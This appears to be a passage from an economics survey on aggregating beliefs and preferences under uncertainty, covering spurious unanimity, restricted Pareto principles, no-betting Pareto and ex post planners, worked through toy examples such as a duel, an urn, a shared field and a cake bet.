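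The discussion so far follows expected utility theory in treating an agent's probabilities and utilities as the agent's reasons for a choice. Mongin suspected that rival theories would face the same problem if they also explained choices by independent beliefs and desires. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example in a theory that represents beliefs by sets of probabilities. Two politicians with opposed ideologies share the same set, and their agreement is still spurious.

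### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, gave the problem its best-known illustration. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, and either may back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A gentleman who gives himself a probability $p$ of winning therefore wants to fight if

$$p - 5(1-p) > 0,$$

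that is, if $p$ is above 5/6. If each is 90% sure that he will win, each values the duel at 0.4 and prefers it to staying at home. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, society must then prefer it as well.

No shared estimate of the odds could make both men want to fight, because each would need a chance of winning above 5/6, and their chances can't add up to more than 1. A planner who adds the two utilities with equal weights would also reject the duel. The total is −4 whoever wins and 0 if nobody fights, so the planner doesn't need to judge which man is the better shot.

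Gilboa and colleagues claim that the gentlemen's agreement cannot justify the duel, but they don't argue that society should prevent it. They object only to agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs, whereas Mongin objects to agreement that rests on conflicting reasons of any kind.

### When both agents think the same event unlikely

Mongin designed his urn example to show that a planner can go wrong by following agents even when they give an event the same probability. One ball in ten was white. Two people each saw only their own draw and said how likely it was that the number of white balls drawn was even. The table gives their answers for every combination of draws.

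| Balls drawn | First answer | Second answer | Average | Number of white balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both white | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Even |
| First white, second black | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Odd |
| Both black | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Even |

In every case, the planner can work out the last column from the answers, and the average is wrong, even where the two people agree.

The mistake carries over from probabilities to preferences. Imagine that the two agents are offered a choice between a bet that the number is even and a bet that it is odd, with the same prize for each. Both want the prize, and after drawing white balls both give "odd" a probability of 0.9, so they prefer the bet on "odd" and share the beliefs and values behind that preference. The planner should still choose the bet on "even", so a Pareto principle that covered only agents with matching beliefs and values would also fail here.

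They agree for conflicting reasons. The first person is 90% sure that only the first ball was white, and the second is 90% sure that only the second was. Each knows that the hypothesis the other favours is false. The only possibility that neither can rule out is that both balls were white, which both consider unlikely.

The example depends on private information that the planner can infer from the answers, and the problem disappears once the two people hear each other's answers. But Mongin conjectured that for any fixed number of such exchanges, one could design an example in which the agents' unanimous answers are still misleading.

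### What agents can learn from each other's opinions

This conjecture is closely related to the theorem that people with the same prior probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they give an event $A$ different probabilities. Aumann (1976) proved the theorem in a few lines in *Agreeing to Disagree*.

Let $K$ be the smallest event that is common knowledge between two such people, so that $K$ contains every possibility they cannot publicly rule out. The first person's information divides $K$ into separate parts. In each part, that person must give $A$ the same probability $q_1$, because otherwise the figure would not be common knowledge. Averaging over the parts then gives $q_1$ as the probability of $A$ given $K$ alone. The same reasoning applies to the second person, so

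$$q_1 = P(A \mid K) = q_2.$$

The argument also covers a planner who has the same prior and knows only $K$. That planner's probability for $A$ is also $P(A \mid K)$, so the planner should agree with them.

Two people with the same prior can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, pictured here as a hidden card numbered 1 to 4. Clara learns whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4), and Dev learns only whether it is the 4. Each then assigns a probability to the event that the card is 1 or 4. If the card is 1, Clara's probability is 1/2 and Dev's is 1/3. Clara knows Dev's figure because she knows the card isn't 4, and Dev knows hers because it would be 1/2 for either pair. But as far as Dev can tell, the card might be 3, and then Clara would not know whether he had seen the 4. So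 he doesn't know that she knows his figure.

If they tell each other their probabilities, this gap closes. Dev says 1/3, so everyone learns that the card isn't 4. If the card were 3, Clara would now say 0. She says 1/2 again, which rules out 3, so Dev learns that the card is 1 or 2 and changes his probability to 1/2. The theorem implies that people with a common prior who keep exchanging probabilities will end up with the same one.

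Two people may agree on a probability without having pooled everything they know. If half the balls in Mongin's urn were white, both people would answer 0.5 whatever they drew, and neither would learn anything from hearing the other's answer. They could still have settled the question by showing each other the balls. A planner who can ask for people's evidence should therefore not ask only for their probabilities.

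A disagreement that survives full discussion may come from different priors, or from one party having processed the evidence badly. Harsanyi held that rational people with the same information must have the same probabilities. Aumann thought that strong disagreements between people who respect each other might be evidence against this view, though not conclusive, since they may suspect each other of systematic bias.

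Defenders of unanimity could reply to the urn example that the Pareto principle was meant only for priors. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, answer that a prior in one setting results from learning in another, and that the opinions a planner meets in practice usually reflect earlier evidence. They think it more useful to ask whether the planner can extract information from the agents' opinions. If the planner cannot, as may be the case with two schools of forecasters who have read the same data, the urn example gives no reason to depart from a unanimous probability.

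Even then, a planner may doubt the forecasters. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a decision-maker who consults experts with different priors and public evidence. She accepts their valuation of an act when they agree on the probabilities, but begins to doubt their expertise when different probabilities lead them to the same valuation. This seems sensible for an insurer who hired the experts for their knowledge, but it would be a strange way to treat Ruth and Sam, who own the field.

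### Conflicting values without uncertainty

Some economists reject the ex ante Pareto principle but trust unanimity once probabilities are settled. Mongin thought that unanimity can mislead even then, and he changed the bridge example to show why. In his version, everyone in L knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the old way of life gone but would rather not help the poor, who might then demand more political influence. The "sentimentalists" want to help the poor but would rather keep the old way of life. Suppose each camp values the effect it wants at 3 and the effect it dislikes at −1. The bridge is then worth 2 to both. Mongin holds that the planner still has no reason to build it, because the two camps' reasons are opposed.

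This conclusion is much harder to accept. Any planner who adds the camps' valuations, with positive weight on each, will favour the bridge, so the planner doesn't have to arbitrate between them. To reject the bridge, the planner would have to combine the sentimentalists' regret for the old way of life with the cynics' dislike of helping the poor, a view that nobody in L holds. With Ruth and Sam, by contrast, averaging the beliefs and the values was enough to overturn the choice they both preferred.

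The example also has the same structure as an ordinary sale. If Ruth sells Sam a tractor, she wants his money but would rather keep the tractor, and he wants the tractor but would rather keep his money. If agreement for opposed reasons did not count, hardly any trade would be an improvement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, avoid this by separating tastes from beliefs. They accept trade that arises from different tastes because tastes cannot be wrong, but when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. Mongin could reply that a bridge changes a whole country while a tractor concerns two people, but that reply depends on who is affected rather than on the conflict between their reasons.

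### Whose decision it is

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, argues that how much unanimity should count depends on the agents' relation to the decision. In one example, two investors will share the profits of a project equally. The project returns ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success exceeds 10%. The first investor gives the events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both therefore put the chance of success at 9% and want to refuse. But averaging their probabilities for each event gives 0.5 and 0.5, which implies a 25% chance of success and favours investing.

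Nehring assumes that each investor knows what the other thinks and that discussion has ended. Neither then believes the 25% figure, and an outsider who imposed it would be overruling both of them about their own money. He offers two defences of their right to refuse it. The "pluralist" defence is that rational people can have different priors, so their disagreement does not show that anyone has made a mistake. The "liberal" defence is that, although someone may have made a mistake, people are entitled to make mistakes in their own affairs. Nehring finds the Pareto principle strong in such cases of "shared self-interest".

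Now suppose the two are trustees who manage the money for a child. They have no stake in the outcome, so their preferences count only as information about what would be good for the child. Responsible people also aren't free to make mistakes at someone else's expense. The pluralist defence no longer works either, because the 25% is the group's summary of its members' opinions, and neither member has to believe it. Nehring's clearest case of such "shared responsibility" is a panel of three judges who must award damages if three legal conditions all hold. Each judge finds a different condition missing, so all three would reject the claim, although a majority holds that each condition is met. Nehring does not think the panel must reject the claim just because all its members would.

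Nehring admits it is odd that either trustee acting alone would rightly refuse the investment, but the two together may have to make it. The decision also depends on how they combine their opinions. If they average their probabilities for the project's success, they get 9% and refuse. Nehring answers that each trustee's 9% adds no information, because the events are independent and the trustee calculated it from opinions about them. That is a good reason to start from the separate events, but it does not show that 0.5 is the right summary of 0.9 and 0.1. The geometric mean gives 0.3 for each event, and so 9% again for the project.

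Alice and Bob are closer to the investors than to the trustees. For a planner who divided the cake for them and gave them equal weight, the bet would be a mild version of the duel, because it yields a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while the even split yields 40. Mongin's argument leaves this planner free to choose the split. But the argument concerns what binds a third party, and Alice and Bob each have a sufficient reason of their own to sign a contract. Mongin also distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide, and he doubts that spurious agreement discredits democratic decisions. A contract is a decision too, and consent gives it a standing that a shared preference alone would lack.

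Unanimity also has a practical role in a contract, because either owner can refuse to sign a policy that looks worse to them than no deal, even if agreement has no moral authority. An outsider's opinion matters again when the parties need help, for instance if Alice asks a court to hold Bob to the bet after the cake turns out to be red. The court needs its own reason to enforce the bet, but Bob's promise can be that reason, so the court doesn't have to judge whose beliefs were sensible.

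Consent is a weaker defence when those who consent are acting for others. If nations agreed to share a powerful AI system, as Critch and Russell hope, their governments would be risking their citizens' interests on their own beliefs, much as trustees do when they invest a child's money. The liberal defence applies to mistakes people make with their own interests, so it would not cover a government whose confident forecast proved wrong.

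## Counting unanimity only where beliefs are compatible

A planner who accepts Mongin's argument may disregard the agreement about the bridge, but a planner who disregarded every agreement would no longer be acting for the agents. Economists have therefore proposed weaker versions of the ex ante Pareto principle, which require the planner to follow unanimous preferences only where the agents' beliefs are compatible. They have defined compatibility in several ways. A strict definition leaves few unanimous preferences for the planner to follow, but if the definition is too loose, the planner must again accept some bets.

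### Acts whose probabilities everyone shares

In the paper that introduced the duel, Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto condition only to what they call lotteries, which are acts whose outcomes depend only on events that all agents consider equally probable. If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too. A coin toss between orchard and pasture is a lottery for Ruth and Sam. They both prefer to keep the field, but the planner need not share that preference, because the outcome depends on the canal and they have different beliefs about it.

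Suppose the agents and the group all maximize expected utility and have finely divisible beliefs, as in Savage's theory. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the restricted condition then holds exactly when

$$u_0 = \sum_i a_i u_i + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_0 = \sum_i v_i p_i, \quad \sum_i v_i = 1.$$

The group's utility is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, and its probability is a weighted sum of their probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem would lead us to expect the result for utilities. The result for probabilities is more surprising, because the condition covers only events on which the agents agree, yet it restricts what the group may believe about the canal.

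The proof starts with an event $E$ to which both owners give probability 1/2, and two outcomes that the group does not consider equally good, say a sale and an orchard. Both owners are indifferent between "sale if $E$, orchard otherwise" and the reverse. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give $E$ probability 1/2.

Now take two events, $F$ and $G$, that Ruth considers equally likely and that Sam also considers equally likely, though his figure may differ from hers. Toss a fair coin and consider the event "heads and $F$, or tails and not $G$". Each owner $i$ gives it the probability

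$$\tfrac12 p_i(F) + \tfrac12\,[1 - p_i(G)] = \tfrac12.$$

The group gives it 1/2 too, by the first step, so the group must also consider $F$ and $G$ equally likely. (The proof needs no actual coin, because a theorem of Aleksei Lyapunov guarantees that an event with the right probabilities exists when beliefs are finely divisible.) The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the probabilities that Ruth and Sam give it. Mixing events in other proportions shows that the group's probability changes at a steady rate with theirs, just as the group's value for acts did in the two-agent proof, so it is a weighted sum of theirs. The weights add up to 1 because everyone gives probability 1 to an event that is sure to happen.

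It follows that if the agents all assign an event the same probability, the group does too. Lotteries are then gambles with known probabilities, so by Harsanyi's theorem the group's utility is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities.

The planner can use different weights for beliefs and utilities. If Ruth is a hydrologist, the planner might give her beliefs a weight of 0.9 and still count the owners' utilities equally. The planner then gives the canal a probability of 0.75 but still sells, because with equal weights on the utilities a sale beats both the orchard and the pasture. If Ruth's utilities also had a weight of 0.8, the planner would keep the field, because keeping it would have an expected utility of 0.65, compared with 0.58 for selling.

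The theorem also doesn't require the weights to be positive. With weights of 1.2 on Ruth's beliefs and −0.2 on Sam's, the planner would give the canal a probability of 0.9, higher than either owner does. A weight can also be zero, so the group may still copy one agent. Gilboa and colleagues note that extra conditions of the kind Harsanyi and Mongin used rule out such cases. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, exclude negative weights with a single "belief-proof" Pareto condition, which restricts unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. They prove that this condition is equivalent to averaging beliefs and utilities separately, both in Savage's framework and in Anscombe and Aumann's. A group that averages with equal weights satisfies the condition and sells the field, so the condition doesn't require the group to follow the owners'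 wish to keep it.

Gilboa and colleagues cite Howard Raiffa in support of averaging. In 1968 Raiffa considered experts who supply both probabilities and utilities. He noticed that they might all prefer one option while their averaged probabilities and utilities favoured another, and he thought the averages should decide. Gilboa and colleagues also draw a political lesson from their theorem. They argue that a government with a narrow majority can't use the impossibility theorems as an excuse to represent only that majority, because the theorems rest on an implausible version of unanimity.

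Ceron and Vergopoulos propose a compromise for a planner who does not want to choose between the averages and the owners' shared preference. It weakens two principles at once. The group must prefer an act if every agent prefers it and it also yields the outcome the group ranks higher in every state. Where these two considerations conflict, neither binds the group. The resulting rule mixes the weighted sum of the agents' own expected utilities with an expected utility calculated from a group belief. With equal weights throughout, keeping the field is worth 0.75 on the first component and 0.5 on the second, while selling it is worth 0.55 on both. The group therefore keeps the field if the first component makes up more than a fifth of the mixture. The rule makes the trade-off explicit, but the planner still has to choose the proportion.

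### Agreement that a single belief could support

Requiring identical beliefs excludes many harmless deals. Gilboa and colleagues' "No-Betting-Pareto Dominance" gives the example of Agnes, a computer scientist with an idea for a company. The company will earn $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 0.9 chance of success but will not risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, thinks the chance is only 0.3, but he cares only about expected profit, and he supplies the $1 million in return for half the earnings. By his estimate, his expected profit is 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million.

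Agnes and Barry disagree about the company's chances, but that is not why they both want the deal. Barry gains on average if the chance of success is above 1/6, and Agnes, who no longer risks anything, gains at any chance above zero. They would have signed the same contract if both had put the chance at 0.3, or both at 0.9.

Under no-betting Pareto, an agreement counts if every agent involved prefers the new act by their own beliefs and there is also a single probability, which nobody needs to hold, under which all of them would prefer it. An agent is involved if the choice makes a difference to that agent in at least one state.

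Alice and Bob's bet on the cake meets the first condition but not the second. If the probability of red is $q$, the bet is worth $30q$ to Alice and $30(1-q)$ to Bob, and an even split is worth 20 to each. For both to gain, we need

$$30q > 20 \quad\text{and}\quad 30(1-q) > 20.$$

The first inequality requires $q$ to be above 2/3 and the second requires it to be below 1/3, so the agreement does not count. The milder bet, in which the robot sometimes splits the cake, also fails, because its total value to the two owners is below 40 whatever the colour. Ruth and Sam's agreement to keep the field fails as well, because Ruth would keep it only if the canal's probability were above 0.6, and Sam only if it were below 0.5.

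In the reverse of the cake trade, Alice and Bob swap a risky inheritance for half a cake each. A will leaves the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Their beliefs are less extreme than before, with Alice giving red a probability of 0.6 and Bob giving it 0.4. Each values the inheritance at 18 and would rather have half a cake for certain. Their agreement to swap counts because both would also agree under any shared probability of red between 1/3 and 2/3. Unlike the original bet, which created a risk, the swap removes one. Gilboa and colleagues prove more generally that if everyone's share of money starts out the same in every state, and nobody likes risk for its own sake, no redistribution passes the test.

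A planner can check the second condition without knowing anyone's beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues show that a suitable shared probability exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the involved agents' utilities, the new act yields a higher weighted total in at least one state. With equal weights, the bet yields 30 in each state and the split yields 40, so no such probability exists.

The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state, the other picks an agent, and the first player wins that agent's gain in that state. A probability under which every agent gains on average is a randomized strategy for the first player that wins on average against any choice of agent. By the minimax theorem, such a strategy exists exactly when the first player could win on average after learning how the opponent randomizes. The opponent's randomization is a weighting of the agents, and the first player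 can best reply to it with a single state.

Trades that fail the test also expose the parties to exploitation. An onlooker who sees the parties agree to such a trade can design a bet that at least two of them would accept even if they started with no risk, and can charge them for it. The onlooker needs to know their utilities but not their exact probabilities. Trades that pass reveal no disagreement that an onlooker could exploit in this way.

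The criterion is cautious because it ranks one act above another only if the agents themselves prefer it. Suppose Alice and Bob have already made their bet, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The criterion does not justify replacing the bet with an even split, which both of them like less, or replacing an even split with the bet. Whichever arrangement they start from therefore stands, and a planner who must choose between the two from scratch needs another principle.

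### How unrealistic the shared belief may be

The shared probability can be far-fetched, since nobody has to hold it. Suppose the bet includes an extra clause saying that if the cake is blue, the robot buys a second cake and gives each owner a whole one. Alice and Bob both consider blue impossible, so the clause is worthless to them. But if blue had a probability of 1/2, and red and green 1/4 each, the bet would be worth 22.5 to each owner, so it now passes the criterion. Gilboa and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which somebody adds a state of "eternal bliss" to the model, and they concede that users of the criterion have to define the states carefully.

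*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) examines a stricter rule, under which every agent must expect to gain according to each agent's beliefs. The bet fails this rule even with the blue clause, because by Alice's beliefs Bob would still expect only 3 from it. Agnes and Barry's contract still passes, because both their estimates are above 1/6. Expected gains are weighted sums of probabilities, so a trade that passes under each agent's beliefs also passes under every average of them.

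Gilboa and colleagues did not restrict the shared probability to such averages because, if conflicting beliefs show that at least one agent is wrong, all of them may be. In their example, Amy gives three states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and Bruce gives them 0.3, 0.325 and 0.375. A trade benefits Amy if the first state is more likely than the third, and benefits Bruce if the second is more likely than the first, so both want it. For a shared probability to support the trade for both, it must make the second state more likely than the third. No average of their beliefs does, because neither of them thinks the second state is more likely than the third. Yet probabilities of 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3 would support the trade, and those are not far from what Amy and Bruce believe. Rejecting the trade over such a small difference seems harsh, although the blue clause shows what can happen when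 any probability is allowed.

The same worry limits when a planner can average beliefs. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) considers a utilitarian planner who suspects that all the agents' beliefs are misspecified and wants a policy robust to such errors. This planner acts on the beliefs of a single agent, and can average beliefs only if the agents' tastes differ and they have some beliefs in common.

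All these tests assume that each agent has one probability. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the original definition may be too narrow for non-Bayesian agents.

### Agreement in the limit

Pivato and Tchouante object to using one theorem to settle both the group's beliefs and its utilities. How much each person's interests should count is an ethical question, while what to expect of the county is a factual one, so good answers may have to meet different standards. They therefore look for a kind of unanimity that determines the group's utilities but not its beliefs.

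They find it in events that people with very different beliefs consider almost equally likely. Suppose next June's river level will be a number between 0 and 1 on a gauge. Ruth expects a high level, and the density of her probability at level $x$ is $2x$. Sam expects a low one, with density $2(1-x)$. They disagree about whether the level will exceed one half (0.75 against 0.25), but hardly at all about its later decimal digits:

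| Digit of the river level | Ruth's probability that it is odd | Sam's probability that it is odd |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Third | 0.5005 | 0.4995 |

Henri Poincaré used the same idea in 1912 to explain why it is reasonable to assign definite probabilities to a roulette wheel's results without knowing exactly how the wheel produces them.

Pivato and Tchouante's axiom concerns sequences of acts that depend on later and later digits, or on other events with this property. If every agent eventually prefers one sequence to another, by a margin that does not shrink to zero, the group must not eventually have the opposite preference. They prove that if the agents maximize expected utility and agree about at least one pair of objective lotteries, the axiom holds exactly when the group's utility is a sum of the agents' utilities with nonnegative weights,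 plus a constant.

The axiom doesn't restrict the group's beliefs at all. If an act yields outcome $x_k$ on an event whose probability approaches $q_k$ for everybody, its value to each agent approaches

$$\sum_k q_k\,u(x_k),$$

which does not depend on the agent's own probabilities. "Orchard if the digit is odd, pasture otherwise" is worth close to 0.5 to Ruth for late enough digits, whatever she thinks about the canal or the river. The group could put the canal at 0.99 and still satisfy the axiom.

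Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate axiom for beliefs, based on a result of Mongin's. It covers only choices between acts that have the same two possible outcomes, where all the agents and the group agree on which outcome is better. If all agents prefer one such act, so must the group. This holds exactly when the group's probability is a weighted average of the agents' probabilities, and it does not determine the group's utilities. Ruth and Sam don't rank any pair among orchard, pasture and sale the same way, so applying the axiom to them would require another outcome, such as a flood, that both consider worse than a sale. The planner could then compare bets in which the owners get either a sale or a flood, and the group's probability for the canal would have to lie between 0.3 and 0.8.

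*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* uses a related "common-taste" principle, which counts unanimity wherever the agents do not disagree about how good the relevant outcomes are. The principle applies to agents with sets of probabilities, but it also leads to averaging when each agent has only one.

### Beliefs that match by accident

Agents seldom give exactly the same probability to an event that matters for their decision. Savage's axioms guarantee that events with agreed probabilities exist, but Pivato and Tchouante point out that a planner would need precise knowledge of everybody's beliefs to recognize them. One such event for Ruth and Sam is "the canal comes and a coin lands heads, or it does not come and the coin lands tails". Both give it a probability of 1/2, and neither has any reason to care about it. The theorem on averaging applies to the canal as well as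 to such contrived events only because it also requires the group to satisfy Savage's axioms. The planner's decision to sell the field therefore depends more on this requirement than on anything the owners agree on.

Even when the agents' beliefs agree, their agreement can mislead the planner. In Mongin's urn, both people gave the same probability to an event because each had seen only one ball. Pivato and Tchouante construct a similar case in which the planner has private evidence too. Two agents and a planner each receive a different clue, and each then gives an event $G$ a probability of 1/4. Both agents prefer outcome $x$ to outcome $y$, so both prefer the act "$y$ if $G$, $x$ otherwise" to its reverse. Because they share the tastes and probabilities behind this preference, the restricted condition requires the planner to follow it. But any two of the clues together would make $G$ certain,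 so the act is certain to produce $y$.

This failure is hard to excuse, because a planner who knew the agents' beliefs well enough to apply the condition could already work out what they had seen. Each agent gives probability zero to the states that their clue rules out, and the planner need only combine the exclusions. Linear pooling discards this information, because an average gives a state positive probability if any agent with positive weight does. (It also fits badly with learning, since averaging and then updating on new evidence generally gives a different result from updating first.)

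Agreement about late decimal digits is much less vulnerable to private evidence. Learning that the canal will come might change Ruth's whole view of the river level, but in the limit it would not change her probability that a digit is odd. The planner therefore counts the same agreements whatever private evidence the agents have received. Private evidence remains a problem for Pivato and Tchouante's axiom for beliefs. The two bets in the urn example have the same two outcomes, so the axiom requires the planner to make the wrong bet when both people have drawn white balls. But the belief axiom is separate from the axiom for utilities, so a planner can drop it and still have a reason to add up the agents' interests.

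The agents could also talk before the planner consults them. Billot and Qu (2022), in *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, model deliberation as repeated averaging. In each round, each person adopts an average of everyone's current beliefs, including their own, weighted by how much they trust each person. Suppose Ruth trusts herself and Sam equally, while Sam gives his own opinion a weight of 3/4 and Ruth's 1/4. After one round, Ruth's probability for the canal falls from 0.8 to 0.55 and Sam's rises from 0.3 to 0.425. Further rounds bring both to about 0.467, which gives Ruth's original opinion a weight of 1/3 and Sam's 2/3. Billot and Qu apply the same procedure to tastes.

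If the two used geometric averages, they would settle at about 0.474 instead, so deliberation alone does not determine the group's belief. Billot and Qu select among the possible outcomes with a weak Pareto condition, which applies when everyone prefers an act after combining their own beliefs with the agreed tastes, or their own tastes with the agreed beliefs. The condition holds exactly when the consensus is a weighted arithmetic average. But their model represents people who give way to each other without exchanging evidence. If both start with 0.1 in the urn example, they stay at 0.1 however many rounds they go through, although the true answer is 1.

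### What counts as an agent's belief

Every restricted principle separates agents' beliefs from their values, but their choices alone do not determine how to separate the two unless we assume state-independence. Pivato and Tchouante report in an earlier version of their paper that the economist Darrell Duffie and Sprumont rejected this approach partly for that reason.

The problem affects actual verdicts, as Ruth's preferences show. Her choices also fit the alternative description given earlier, with a probability of 0.5 for the canal. Keeping the field is then worth 1.6 with the canal and 0 without it, and selling is worth 0.96 and 0.24. Give her a hypothetical probability $q$ and leave these utilities unchanged. She then prefers keeping the field if

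$$1.6q > 0.96q + 0.24(1-q),$$

which holds for any $q$ above about 0.27. Sam still prefers keeping it if $q$ is below 0.5. Any probability between the two now supports the agreement, so it passes the no-betting test that it failed before, although neither owner would choose differently between any two acts.

Gilboa and colleagues would answer that probabilities mean more than this. People argue over whether a probability is reasonable, consult experts about it and change it when they learn something, but they do not treat tastes that way. A planner can rule out one of the two descriptions by asking Ruth how likely she thinks the canal is. This is a good reply where people can report their beliefs, but the planner must then rely on what they say as well as what they choose.

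### Overriding consent

The cake belongs to Alice and Bob, even if everyone knows exactly what they believe. If the robot splits it, each loses 7 units of expected utility by their own estimate, to meet a standard neither accepted. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that someone might extend consumer sovereignty from tastes to beliefs and leave people free to make such trades. They don't hold that view, but they are cautious about policy and present their criterion mainly as a qualification to the argument that free financial markets benefit everyone.

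Gilboa and colleagues make a limited suggestion for regulators. Before or after a large financial transaction, a regulator might require the parties to set out the possible states, what each party held beforehand, what they exchanged, and a single belief under which no party loses. The regulator would specify the utility functions, making a pension fund's more risk-averse than a hedge fund's. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for this is strongest where institutions manage other people's money. A pension fund could hardly defend earning half the market's return by saying that it had adopted a more optimistic belief than the market's on its members' behalf. Nehring's distinction between investors and trustees leads to the same conclusion, since the fund's managers are not risking their own savings.

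Alice and Bob have no such clients, and no-betting Pareto gives a planner no reason to forbid their bet. A planner who insisted on the even split would also have to prevent side contracts, because Alice and Bob could recreate the bet by agreeing, before anyone looked at the cake, that the loser would give the winner half a cake.

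## Judging by the planner's own probabilities

No-betting Pareto leaves the choice between the cake bet and the even split open. The "ex post school" in welfare economics, whose members include Peter Hammond, gives the planner a rule that ranks every pair of acts. The planner takes a weighted sum of the agents' utilities for each outcome, then takes the expectation of that sum under a probability $p_0$ of the planner's own:

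$$W(f) = \sum_s p_0(s)\,\big[a_1u_1(f(s)) + \dots + a_nu_n(f(s))\big].$$

The agents' probabilities do not appear in this formula. If the planner gives red a probability of one half, the planner calculates that the bet is worth 15 each to Alice and Bob, although each of them values it at 27. Half a cake is worth 20 to each. With equal weights, the planner therefore splits the cake, although both agents would prefer the bet.

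Such a planner has one probability and one utility function for all states, as Savage's axioms require. With positive weights, the rule also satisfies the ex post Pareto principle, because an outcome that everybody prefers has a higher weighted sum, so the planner gives up only the ex ante principle. Mongin remarks that the school's name is slightly misleading, since its planner chooses before the uncertainty is resolved, just as the agents do. The school's position depends on whether people's probabilities differ, and when the agents and the planner agree on the probabilities, it accepts unanimity about acts as well.

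With equal weights, the planner's probability doesn't affect this choice, because the bet yields a total of 30 whatever the colour. Unequal weights don't give the planner a reason to bet either, just as they gave the fixed-weight robot no reason to look at the colour.

In Ruth and Sam's case, the planner's choice can depend on the probability used. If Ruth's utilities again have a weight of 0.8 and Sam's 0.2, the planner keeps the field only if the planner's probability for the canal is above about 0.63. A planner who adopted Ruth's estimate would keep the field, and one who adopted Sam's would sell it, even though Sam wants to keep it.

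### Where the planner's probability comes from

The ex post school explains how to form the planner's utilities but not how to form the probability. The only advice Mongin finds, which he calls "rather vague", is that the planner should take all relevant information into account. For the canal, this might mean reading the county's budget or hiring an engineer. The planner could also average the owners' probabilities, an approach that the theorem of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler supports.

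Averaging the agents' probabilities can waste information, even when the planner has no evidence beyond their beliefs. Suppose the planner starts with a probability of one half for red, and Alice and Bob have each seen a different clue that points to the right colour nine times in ten. Alice's clue points to red and Bob's to green. If the clues err independently, they cancel, and the planner stays at one half, which is also the average of 0.9 and 0.1. But if both clues had pointed to red, Alice and Bob would each have given red a probability of 0.9, and any average would also have been 0.9. The planner should instead multiply their odds of 9 to 1, which gives 81 to 1, or a probability of about 0.99.

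An ex post planner needs to know what the agents believe as well as how they value outcomes, because their beliefs may reflect evidence the planner lacks. In Mongin's urn example, the planner can infer from the agents' preferences between bets what they have drawn from the urn. The example refutes the claim, which defenders of the ex post approach sometimes make, that it needs less information than its rivals. A good ex post planner therefore asks the agents what they believe, treats the answers as evidence, and may still override a preference they share.

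This works less well if Alice and Bob have seen the same evidence but started from different priors. The planner then learns nothing new about the cake from their answers, and relies on a prior that may be no better founded than theirs.

### Colours and coins

In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (2020), Mongin and Pivato ask how much unanimity an ex post planner can still respect. They divide the uncertainty into two sources, which they call subjective and objective. For the cake, the subjective source could be its colour, and the objective source could be a coin that the robot may toss. The agents have different probabilities for the colour but the same probabilities for the coin. Mongin and Pivato derive these shared probabilities from axioms on preferences alone, rather than assuming them.

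With two sources of uncertainty, there is an intermediate stage at which everyone knows the colour but nobody has tossed the coin. Suppose the cake is red, and the robot can either split it or toss the coin for all of it. Both owners prefer the split, by 20 to 15. Mongin and Pivato consider a planner who maximizes expected utility and follows unanimous preferences, both at this stage and about final outcomes. They prove that the planner must share the agents' probabilities for the coin and value each outcome by a weighted sum of their utilities. The planner's probability for the colour need not be an average of the agents' probabilities or have any other connection with them.

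The planner cannot respect much more than this. If the planner also had to follow unanimous preferences about bets on the colour once the coin had landed, Alice, Bob and the planner would all need the same probability for red.

Mongin and Pivato's other compromise keeps the ex ante Pareto principle in full. The planner adds up the agents' own expected utilities and assigns no probability of their own to the colour. Once the colour is known, each agent's weight is proportional to the probability the agent gave that colour, as with the robot's priority weights. Mongin and Pivato see some merit in this, since good predictors probably made better provisions and may deserve a reward. But poor predictors are probably less well prepared and may need compensation, and one might think that social ethics should not depend on who guessed right.

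They see two advantages in the ex post compromise. It does not have to respect spurious unanimity, and it avoids an objection to linear pooling that they call "complementary ignorance". But it avoids linear pooling by not specifying the planner's probability for the colour, so the planner still has to find one.

### Verdicts that hold under every belief

A planner may be able to reach a verdict without choosing a probability at all. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, illustrate this with an anecdote about the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson, the author of *The Theory of Syndicates*. Stiglitz was 90% sure that a pillow contained natural down, and Wilson was 90% sure that it did not. They agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would replace it for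 $50. Each man therefore expected to gain

$$0.9 \times 50 - 0.1 \times 100 = 35$$

dollars, but between them they were certain to lose $50. By Stiglitz's own belief, Wilson could expect to lose $85, which is more than Stiglitz stood to gain. Brunnermeier and colleagues call this harm an externality, though one of the three disagrees with that use of the word.

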